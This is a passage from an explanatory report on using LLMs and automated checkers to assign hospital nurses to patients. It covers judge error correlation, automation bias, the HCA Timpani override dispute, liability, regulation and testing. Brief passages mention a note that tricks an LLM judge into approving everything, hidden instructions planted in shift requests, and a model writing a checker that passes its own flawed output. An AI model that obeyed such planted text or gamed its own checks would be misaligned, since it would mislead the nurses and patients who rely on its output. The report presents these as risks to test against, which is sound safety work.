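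The strongest models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

If two judges each err in 8% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both err in 0.64% of cases. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors were 7.7 times as common as that, which would be about 5% of cases. So when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong more than half the time. A majority vote of the three judges was right on 93.3% of the pairs, hardly better than one judge. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the vote did worse than the average judge (68% against 71%).

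In this test, models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company, so mixing developers made little difference. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones made the errors more varied, but all eleven voting together were right less often than the best three.

More accurate models may make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the share was higher for pairs of accurate models.

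A unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. None of these studies measured shared errors on rosters, where a total is either over the limit or not, and the correlation between errors could be higher or lower there.

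The same problem arises if an LLM writes the checker. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements* (2025) describes the case where a model's answer and its checker are both flawed but agree. If a model reads R4 backwards, it could make the same mistake in both the assignment and the checker, and the assignment would pass.

Confidence scores need testing before anyone relies on them. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 assignments, about 90 of them should comply. Vote shares are a crude measure of confidence. The three-vote panel in *trajectory-judge* (2026) could report only two levels, two-thirds or 100%.

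### Jobs that suit an LLM reviewer

Many written rules are only partly suited to code. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, so using an LLM for that wastes money. Deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgment, and a program that just looks for the word "conflict" would certify disclosures that nobody had assessed. The paper also warns against letting an LLM decide which parts should go to code.

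The same division applies to continuity of care. A program can count how many patients keep yesterday's nurse, but it can't detect that a change hardly matters for P8 and would upset P5, who is frightened and has only just begun to trust Chloe. An LLM that receives the handover notes might point this out. A program can also require one experienced nurse per shift, while a reviewer could notice that the only experienced nurse has the two sickest patients and no time to help Chloe.

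An LLM can also compare the hospital's policy document with the coded rules and list any sentence that no rule covers. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies for customer-service agents into fixed tests. An LLM judge given the full policy then flagged 14 actions that had passed the tests but broke clauses nobody had coded. Adding two missing clauses to the scoring rules raised the measured breach rate in the retail tests from 3.3% to 6.9%, even with the automatic safeguards on.

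On the invented ward, such a comparison might reveal that the rules omit California's requirement that a registered nurse assess Dev's patients, an omission that U-Define's confirmation step would miss. False alarms add fairly little work here, since a person can look up each suggested omission and the ward needs to do this only when the policy or the code changes. If the comparison finds no omissions, the rules may still be incomplete.

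The same judge was much less reliable on rules that code can test. It disagreed with the program in 77 cases, and in 30 of those it was wrong about such a rule.

### How well judges match clinicians

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinical specialists. Both groups compared AI tools' answers to questions that clinicians had asked while treating patients. They did not review staffing. Both saw the answers without names and in random order.

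The study used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each model's ranking of the answers matched the specialists' ranking. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200. Ignoring ties, Gemini put about 73% of pairs in the same order as the specialists, Claude 63% and GPT-5.5 40%. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The differences between answers also tended to be bigger in the models' judgements than in the specialists'.

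LLM judges do much better on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 handled tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. When its answers were compared with a clinician's, at least 95% of the items it identified were correct, and it found at least 96% of those it should have found. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that LLM judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring instructions and models.

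### Conditions for using one

Before a ward relies on a model to review assignments, it should measure how well the model agrees with its own charge nurses, separately for each question the model will answer. A model that is good at spotting breaks in continuity may still be poor at judging the mix of experience. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends this approach for clinical judges and cites a comparison in which even the best of five LLMs matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the LLMs helped little.

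Several charge nurses should judge the same assignments without seeing the model's verdicts or each other's. If they often disagree, the question is too vague for a model as well. The ward should also count false acceptances and false rejections separately, because overall agreement can be misleading. On the cases in *PROBE*, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people 80% of the time while missing every breach.

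An LLM judge should not be able to overrule the checker. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that if an assignment needs approval from both, adding the judge can't increase the checker's false acceptance rate, because every assignment still has to pass the checker. Even a note that tricks the judge into approving everything can't get an assignment through if the checker rejects it. If approval from either one is enough, the judge can let through assignments that the checker rejects.

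The proof applies to a fixed set of assignments. In a retry loop, a reviewer that rejects good assignments more often than bad ones, as GPT-4 did with graph colourings, would still raise the share of bad ones among those accepted. For rules that are hard to write as code, it may be better to let the reviewer comment on a compliant assignment than to let it require another attempt.

When the reviewer is uncertain, the case should go to a charge nurse. The prompt can offer "unsure" as an answer, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether automated judges can recognise when they lack enough basis for a verdict. A ward can test this by removing the handover note from some cases and counting how often the reviewer still gives a firm answer about continuity. The ward should also refer cases for reasons that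 don't depend on the reviewer answering "unsure", such as a missing record, two verdicts that differ, or a verdict that changes when the nurses are listed in a different order.

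## Human approval and legal responsibility

A charge nurse who receives a finished assignment ten minutes before a shift can usually tell whether it looks like one she would have made, but it is much harder for her to see whether it obeys every rule. Checking the assignment for the invented ward's ten patients takes 52 tests. A ward with 30 patients, eight nurses and the same kinds of rules needs 144 tests, which would take twelve uninterrupted minutes at five seconds each.

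### What a charge nurse can catch

Anyone who knows the ward will notice some faults, such as a new graduate assigned to the sickest patient. The same person can easily overlook other faults that are simple for a checker to find, such as a patient left out of the assignments or a forbidden shift sequence that began in the previous roster.

The charge nurse has an advantage because she knows things the records don't contain. For example, Dev may have hurt his back on Tuesday and be unable to lift P9, or P8's family may have argued with Chloe yesterday.

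A reviewer's time is best spent on the questions that a program can't answer. But people who review a machine's work often look for problems less carefully than they would if they had done the work themselves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A charge nurse would make this error if she approved assigning P7 to Dev even though she knew his licence didn't suit a patient that sick. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. If the screen shows that all seven rules passed, the nurse may not check whether P5's acuity score is still right.

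*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
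|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The product was fictional and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists would make mistakes with a real one.

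Later trials used advice from LLMs. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias in AI-trained physicians who could choose whether to use ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. The trial compared wrong recommendations with error-free ones, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. This is a better test for a ward than comparing doctors with and without AI, because it isolates the harm an error does once people have the tool. The review for psychologists reports that a randomised trial of LLM advice found significant automation bias in physicians' diagnoses.

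Sheikh and Alizai also worked on a follow-up, which tested a nudge against automation bias. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The goal was trust calibration, which means matching the amount of scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Showing the charge nurse how many tries an assignment took serves the same purpose.

Doctors also sometimes gain little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work on up to six cases with or without an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. So pairing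 a person with a good model doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both.

Automation bias doesn't occur in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program did little better than guessing at telling the notes of assisted doctors from those of unassisted ones. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have reacted to a wrong assessment.

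### How far diagnosis resembles staffing

A charge nurse has some advantages over the doctors in these trials, who worked from written cases or images of strangers. She may have spent twelve hours with the patients. She also assigns patients to nurses every day, so she can compare the model's proposal with what she would have done.

Her task is also harder than checking a diagnosis on a test, which has an accepted answer. The invented ward has 718 compliant assignments, a poor one rarely looks absurd, and the arithmetic is tedious to redo by hand. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, and junior staff and non-specialists accept wrong outputs more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging.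 In it, more advanced training protected strongly against automation bias, but the group was too small to establish the size of the effect.

Errors would also be much rarer on a ward than in the experiments, which probably makes them harder to catch. In the earlier calculation for the harder call schedules, 1.8% of the accepted schedules were bad. At that rate, a ward that makes three assignments a day would accept a bad one about every 19 days. A charge nurse who runs one shift in five would accept one roughly every three months, after about 55 good ones. By comparison, the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began.

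This evidence makes it unwise to assume that a charge nurse would catch most bad assignments, though it doesn't measure how many the nurse would approve.

### A review that can work

The review page should leave the counting to the checker and direct the charge nurse to the parts that need her judgment. For the invented ward, it might look like this:

| Part of the page | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules | All 7 passed, none skipped. Ben has 8 of 8 acuity points. |
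| Changes since the last shift | P5 moves from Ben to Chloe. P8 is new. |
| Reasons for extra care | The model needed three tries. P5's acuity score is 14 hours old. |
| Missing facts | "Is there anything about these patients or nurses that the records don't show?" |
| Decision | Approve, change or make by hand, by 6:40. |

The list of changes shortens the review. If eight of the ten patients keep the same nurse, the reviewer can start with the other two. The list should also include changes in the patients' conditions, because an assignment that was fine yesterday may be wrong for someone who got worse overnight.

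The question about missing facts works better if she answers it before seeing the assignment. She can note which patients worry her most and which nurse she would want for each, then compare her notes with the proposal. Once she has seen that P7 is assigned to Dev, she may find reasons to accept it. Nobody seems to have tested this order on staffing decisions, but it takes a minute or two.

There is poor evidence that adding a paragraph in which the LLM explains its choices would help. The review that linked deference to difficult checking also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A model can write a persuasive reason for giving P7 to either Ben or Dev. The values in the checker's report are more useful because she can compare them with what she knows of the patients.

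The person who approves the assignment also needs enough time to reject it. If it arrives ten minutes before the shift and making another by hand takes thirty, she can't realistically reject it, even if policy allows her to. The model's deadline therefore has to leave enough time to make the assignment by hand.

Someone on the ward at that moment should be able to override the model's assignments without calling head office. The program should record what that person changed and why, then run the checker on the new version, since people break rules too. If staff have to justify every change but can approve with one click, they will probably make fewer changes than they should. They may also fear getting into trouble for disagreeing. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) reported that in July 2026 California lawmakers were considering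 a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated systems.

To prepare for an outage, the ward needs a recent printout of its patients, their needs and its nurses' certificates, a blank assignment sheet, and people who can still fill it in. Joe-Ann Fergus, who directs the Massachusetts Nurses Association, warns in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that newer clinicians risk losing skills when they encounter AI early. She is speaking for a union in a contract dispute and about triage, but the concern also applies to assignments. A charge nurse who has only ever approved assignments will have trouble making one when the model fails, which may well happen on the day with the fewest staff. Making one assignment a week by hand would maintain the skill.

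### Every assignment or only the exceptions

A hospital can have a person approve every assignment, or it can automatically release those that comply with the rules and have a person review only the exceptions, such as requests on which the model failed. The second arrangement saves a lot of work, but it removes the only step that could catch faults that no rule covers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with three tries each, the loop accepted 896 assignments, 16 of them bad. If the charge nurse sees only the exceptions, all 16 reach the ward. If she has to approve every assignment, and catches bad ones as often as the radiologists overcame wrong suggestions, she would stop about three of the 16 if she had little experience and about seven if she had a lot. Reading all 896 would take her about 75 hours at five minutes each.

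The radiologists' rates are only a stand-in, and a "bad" assignment in this example is one that breaks a coded rule without the checker catching it. The numbers also omit a benefit of reviewing every assignment. Under an exceptions-only review, no one would see any of the 648 compliant assignments that give P7 to Dev before they went through.

It seems reasonable for a charge nurse to spend five minutes checking how patients are divided at the start of a shift, because she would otherwise make the assignment herself. Smaller decisions, such as a swap that two equally qualified nurses have both requested, are better candidates for automatic release. Someone should still read a random sample of the released decisions, because otherwise staff will learn about a missing rule only from its consequences.

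People can also approve assignments one at a time. TechTarget describes software at UCSF Health's infusion centres that can propose nurses for all of the day's patients or just for the next one. A single assignment is much easier to judge than a full table, but a series of reasonable choices can still overload one nurse, so each nurse's total needs to stay on the screen.

### Timpani and the dispute over overrides

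The best-known dispute over machine-made nurse schedules is about Timpani, which the hospital company HCA Healthcare built with the data company Palantir. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* calls Timpani only "AI-driven", so it isn't evidence about LLMs. But the people who receive its schedules have the same problem as people who receive an LLM's assignments.

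Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* described the process in 2023. The software generates a schedule from a forecast of patient numbers and profiles of the roles each nurse can fill and the shifts they prefer. A manager then reviews the schedule. The article reported that the work used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and had fallen to one. HCA Healthcare says that the software, Timpani, has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours and helps them get the right mix of experience on each shift.

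A manager who spent a whole hour reading a roster of 1,400 entries, like the earlier one for 50 nurses, would have about 2.6 seconds for each. An hour could be enough if the software lists the few entries that need attention, but otherwise it is far too short.

By October 2026, nurses were complaining in public. Twenter (2026), in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, reported ignored shift preferences and staffing concerns at several hospitals. Wells and Park collected similar accounts in a study published in November by the research centre AI Now. According to El Financiero, nurses told them of six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off, and an intensive care shift left badly short of staff.

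Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. The researchers say they can't tell how common these experiences are. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool's effect. It says nurses get 98% of their shift preferences over millions of shifts a year and can request changes and swap shifts in the app.

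Both accounts could be true. Meeting 98% of preferences leaves 20,000 unmet for every million, enough for complaints at several hospitals. The 98% figure also doesn't measure whether a unit had enough nurses, and it comes from the company that built the tool. The union's survey is no more neutral. According to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026), 256 nurses who use Timpani took part, and the results showed a higher likelihood of shifts with too few nurses or the wrong mix of skills. An emergency nurse at the protest said the software created partial shifts that brought in extra people at quiet times and left gaps at busy ones. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software helps hospitals run better and prevents deaths.

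Comparing staffing levels before and after each hospital adopted Timpani, and with levels at hospitals that hadn't yet adopted it, would provide much better evidence than any of these claims. The comparison might still not show whether the software caused a cut or only carried out a manager's lower staffing target.

The sharpest disagreement is about who can change a schedule. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change the published schedule, and that staff could reach the Nashville team that controlled it only through the app. HCA says that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. Perhaps the leaders have that power and Luke's colleagues didn't know whom to ask, but that would hardly help a nurse who needs a change that night. A hospital can prevent this by posting,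 for each shift, the name and phone number of the person who can override the schedule.

### What nurses have won in contracts

Nurses have tried to settle such questions through their contracts. In 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified three-year agreements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* quotes the union as saying that these give nurses "a say in the implementation of new technology". The agreements evidently didn't settle the argument about Timpani. In December 2026, WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* reported that, as bargaining began at 18 facilities, the union wanted HCA to stop using the app. A union leader also accused the app of incorrectly disciplining nurses.

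Other nurses won AI clauses in 2026. A 41-day strike at several New York hospitals began on 10 January and ended in a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that, within months, the union accused Montefiore Medical Center of breaking the contract by laying off 12 nurses who had reviewed patients' records for insurers. Montefiore called the claims inaccurate and misleading. The dispute is about replacing staff rather than assigning them, but it shows how far a union and a hospital can differ over what a general safeguard covers. In November, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reported new protections for nurses at Allegheny General Hospital.

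A say in whether a hospital adopts a tool doesn't include the power to change a particular shift's assignments. A useful staffing clause would name who may override the software, forbid punishment for good-faith overrides, and give the union access to records of both the software and the overrides. National Nurses United wants more than such clauses and, according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), doesn't rule out useful AI but would rather have more nurses and a federal law on staffing ratios.

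### Who answers for the assignment

Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with AI tools without telling them who is responsible for an error. In the United States, Medicare's conditions for hospitals partly answer this question for patient assignments. They require a registered nurse to assign each patient's nursing care according to the patient's needs and the competence of the available staff. Software can draft the assignment, but on a plain reading of the rule, the nurse who approves it is making the assignment.

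Under the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, a nurse who delegates a task also remains accountable for the patient. The person who accepts the task is responsible for doing it properly. If a model suggests that Dev give P4's IV push drugs and a registered nurse passes this on, she is still accountable, because she is supposed to know what his licence allows.

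A nurse who receives an assignment also has a duty to object before the shift if she lacks the training for a patient. If she accepts the patient without objecting, she puts her licence at risk. Under a Texas procedure called safe harbor, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach her duty to patients can ask for a review by other nurses. The law protects her from retaliation and from discipline by the licensing board while she works under protest.

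The hospital has a broader duty than the charge nurse who approves the assignments. Medicare's conditions of participation require hospitals to have enough nurses, and courts in many states hold hospitals liable for their own failures as well as their employees' mistakes. The hospital chooses the software, approves its rules and decides how long the charge nurse has to review the assignments. If it gives her ten minutes and no practical way to reject them, blaming her for approving them would be unfair, and a court might well examine the hospital's conduct first.

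### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on systems that it lists as high-risk. The employment part of the list covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics. This clearly includes a tool that assigns difficult patients to nurses who have worked fast in the past. Whether it includes a tool that uses only certificates and shift times is less clear. Another part of the list explicitly names systems for triaging emergency patients.

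An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task, but it never applies to a system that profiles people. To rely on it, a hospital would have to show that its tool doesn't evaluate its nurses.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires many of the conditions for an effective review. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

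These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the law to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Medical-device law in the United States

US law regulates staffing software less strictly. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including appointment schedules and business analytics, from its definition of a medical device. The Act doesn't mention nurse rosters, but a program that only decides who works when, or divides patients by workload, appears to fit the exclusion.

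Advice about an individual patient's care falls under a separate exclusion with stricter conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. For example, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The boundary between administrative work and advice about patients matters when one tool does both. Adding up acuity scores that nurses entered is administrative. If an LLM reads the charts, rates how urgently each patient needs treatment and shows the rating to clinicians, it is giving advice about patients, even if the product is called a staffing tool. A hospital should therefore ask what each output is for.

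When software is excluded from device law, the FDA doesn't review it before sale. A hospital that buys a purely administrative staffing tool therefore can't assume that the agency has tested it or that anyone has found it safe.

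## Testing the whole system before and during use

If no regulator tests a staffing tool before sale, the hospital has to test it. Testing the model, the checker and the review page separately won't reveal every fault, because some occur between the parts. For example, if the records system sends yesterday's acuity scores, the assignment can be wrong even though every part works as designed.

It makes sense to begin with tests that can't affect patients. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), puts local validation first, followed by silent evaluation, a small pilot, and wider use with audits. For a ward, the sequence could look like this:

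| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past shifts | Compliance on ordinary requests, speed and cost | Faults in live data |
| Hard and infeasible cases | Behaviour on rare, dangerous requests | How often such requests occur |
| Reworded and reordered requests | Whether a good result depended on the wording | Mistakes that every version shares |
| Silent running beside the human decision | Whether the system works with live records and deadlines | How staff react to its proposals |
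| Supervised pilot on one ward | How staff use, change and reject proposals | Rare failures, and other wards |
| Monitored use | Rare failures and gradual decline | Faults that nobody looks for |

### Tests away from the ward

In a replay, a program gives the system the patients, staff and rules from past shifts, and the checker tests the results. Replaying a year of three shifts a day takes 1,095 requests, which would cost less than $300 at the 15 to 24 cents per successful run in the on-call study.

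The replay must use only what the ward knew at the time. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running predictive models inside medical records, warns that retrospective tests can depend on facts that nobody could observe until after the prediction. For example, if a nurse called in sick at 6:50 but the stored roster omits her from the start, the replay is easier than the real shift was.

Good replay results also don't show that patients would have done better. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* replayed 493 hospital admissions. The LLM's antibiotic choices matched a preset benchmark more closely than the clinicians' did, but the paper cautions against treating this as evidence of safety or better care. On a ward, a charge nurse may have had a good reason for separating a nurse from her usual patient but never written it down.

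Past shifts contain few of the requests most likely to go wrong, so a tester has to create some. For example, the tester can take a real shift and remove the only nurse with a chemotherapy certificate, or add patients until very few compliant assignments remain. A solver can confirm which of the altered requests are infeasible. The tester should score feasible and infeasible requests separately, because a system that called every request infeasible would get all the infeasible ones right. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* also requires stress tests with adversarial inputs before live use. For a ward, these should include a shift request that contains a hidden instruction to the model.

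Testers should then submit the same request several times, with the patients, nurses and rules in different orders and some sentences reworded. These changes are best combined, since together they lowered compliance most in SCHEDBench. If one version in ten produces noncompliant assignments, the ward's usual wording may have passed by luck. Swap tests for bias can use the same set-up.

### Silent running

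In a silent trial, the system runs on live data in its intended setting, but clinicians don't see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) show why this matters in *The silent trial*. They had trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one, was 0.90 on images held back from training, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

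In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, the model scored 0.50 and classified every kidney as obstructed. Kwong and colleagues first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, as the training images were JPEGs and the new ones included PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs first raised the score to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

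A staffing system could fail in the same way. If a software update made the records system export acuity as "high" instead of 4, a year of successful replays wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Silent running is harder to evaluate for assignments than for predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which compared predicted and actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions. No outcome shows how a silent assignment would have worked, because the ward used a different one. The hospital can still run the checker on the model's assignment and the ward's, record whether the model met the deadline, and ask charge nurses to compare the two assignments without telling them which is which. The charge nurse on duty must finish her own assignment before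 seeing the model's.

There is little agreement on how to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true at the time. The review found no formal guidelines, and Adelaide University, its lead institution, describes this gap as concerning in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

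### From a pilot to monitored use

In a supervised pilot, one ward uses the system's proposals, and a charge nurse approves each one. This is the first test of how people behave with the system, including whether they read what they approve. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. A ward might stop the pilot if any assignment that breaks a legal limit reaches a patient, or if the charge nurse has to make more than one in ten assignments by hand. Setting these criteria beforehand makes it harder to excuse poor results.

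A cardiology clinic at UI Health in Chicago used ChatGPT-4.0 to schedule nurses on a mix of eight-hour and ten-hour days, according to AONL's *ChatGPT can address nurse-scheduling challenges, study finds*. A nurse manager checked each schedule for coverage and fairness. The model couldn't account for absences, though it did alert her to potential problems. This is a rare example of an LLM scheduling real nurses, but a summary of one clinic's experience doesn't establish a failure rate.

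Frequent use of a system during a pilot doesn't show that it is safe. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot in which 64% of 28 physicians used an LLM daily, followed by hospital-wide use by 1,028 people. The study deliberately measured adoption rather than clinical outcomes.

Once a system is in regular use, someone has to keep reading its output. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an LLM for clinical advice. The model had made harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, the tool helped clinicians remove a risk in their first draft. Counting how often clinicians used the tool would not have revealed these harms or benefits.

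### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Compliance per attempt | Compliant assignments, divided by all attempts, including timeouts |
| Compliance after retries | Feasible requests that end with a compliant assignment, divided by all feasible requests |
| False acceptance rate | Non-compliant assignments that the checker passes, divided by all non-compliant assignments it receives |
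| Severity-weighted violations | Total points for broken rules, divided by the number of assignments |
| Override rate | Proposals that the charge nurse changes or rejects, divided by all proposals |
| Workload balance | The highest total acuity of any nurse minus the lowest |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, falls or missed care, relative to the number of patients or days of care |

Counting timeouts as failures can lower the first measure a lot. On the harder call schedules, 52% of completed schedules complied, but only 34% of all attempts did (13 of 38).

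The checker can't measure its own false acceptances, so a separate second checker must measure them, or a person must do so by reviewing a sample by hand.

Severity weights distinguish a slightly heavy workload from a dangerous assignment. A hospital might give 100 points for assigning a chemotherapy patient to an uncertified nurse, 10 for giving a nurse a fourth patient, and 1 for each acuity point over the cap. It should also list the worst violations individually, because a hundred 1-point violations would add up to the same total as one uncertified nurse.

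A low override rate can mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them. A trainer can help show which is true by giving charge nurses a set of assignments, some with deliberate faults, and counting how many faults they catch. Workload balance needs checking across many shifts as well as daily, because each shift can look reasonable on its own even if the same nurse always gets the heaviest group of patients.

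A pilot on one ward is far too small to show an effect on deaths. A trial would need about 50,000 stays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points, the size found in the Japanese understaffing study, at the usual 5% significance level. Problems that occur more often are easier to measure. In *Predicting Nurse Staffing Requirements From Routinely Collected Data*, a study registered on MedPath, the nurse in charge reports after each shift whether there were enough staff for good care and whether anyone missed a break or left care undone.

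### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each request, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* requests without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system that fails one time in ten would still have a 21% chance of 15 clean runs, so 15 clean runs can't rule it out. The usual convention is to rule out only failure rates that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains, known as the one-sided 95% upper limit:

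1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*. On a ward that makes three assignments a day:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 198 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 64 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 32 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 11 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

The on-call study had 15 clean runs on its easier blocks, so the failure rate there could still be as high as 18%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a hospital needs 299 clean runs, or about 100 days of silent running on one ward. If it wants to allow for one failure, it needs to plan for 473 runs from the start. It shouldn't plan for 299 and add more after a failure, because a tester who can always extend the test will eventually get a good result.

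A system that releases a bad assignment 1% of the time would release about 11 a year on this ward. If instead the model fails 1% of the time and the checker misses 2% of those failures, the system releases a bad assignment for only 0.02% of requests, or about one every four or five years. Demonstrating a rate that low directly would take about 15,000 runs with no bad releases, nearly 14 years of the ward's shifts. It is more practical to measure the model's failure rate and the checker's miss rate separately and multiply them. But the miss rate has to be measured on the kinds of violation this model produces, because a checker misses some kinds more often than others.

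### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. The 15 clean runs in the on-call study were three runs from each of five monthly blocks. If a block is easy, all three runs will probably succeed, so the second and third add little information. In the extreme case where the block alone determines the result, the study has only five independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 18% to 45%. With 60 clean runs per block, or 300 in total, the failure rate would appear to be below 1%, but in that extreme case the upper limit would still be 45%.

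Ten reworded versions of one request have the same problem, and so do consecutive shifts on one ward, which share most of their patients and many of their nurses. A better replay uses shifts picked at random from a whole year and several wards. Repeated runs still measure how much the model's answers vary on a single request.

An overall error rate can also hide frequent errors in a small group of dangerous cases. If the only certified nurse is absent on 5% of shifts, a test of 299 shifts will include about 15 such absences. Even if the model makes no errors on those 15, the upper limit on its error rate for such shifts is 18%, and these are the shifts where errors matter most. The hard cases therefore need a large test of their own.

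### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the hospital tested. Model providers release new versions and hospitals edit their prompts, so a system can change substantially within months. As a reasonable minimum:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Replay, hard cases and reordered requests, then a short silent run |
| New prompt | Replay, hard cases and reordered requests |
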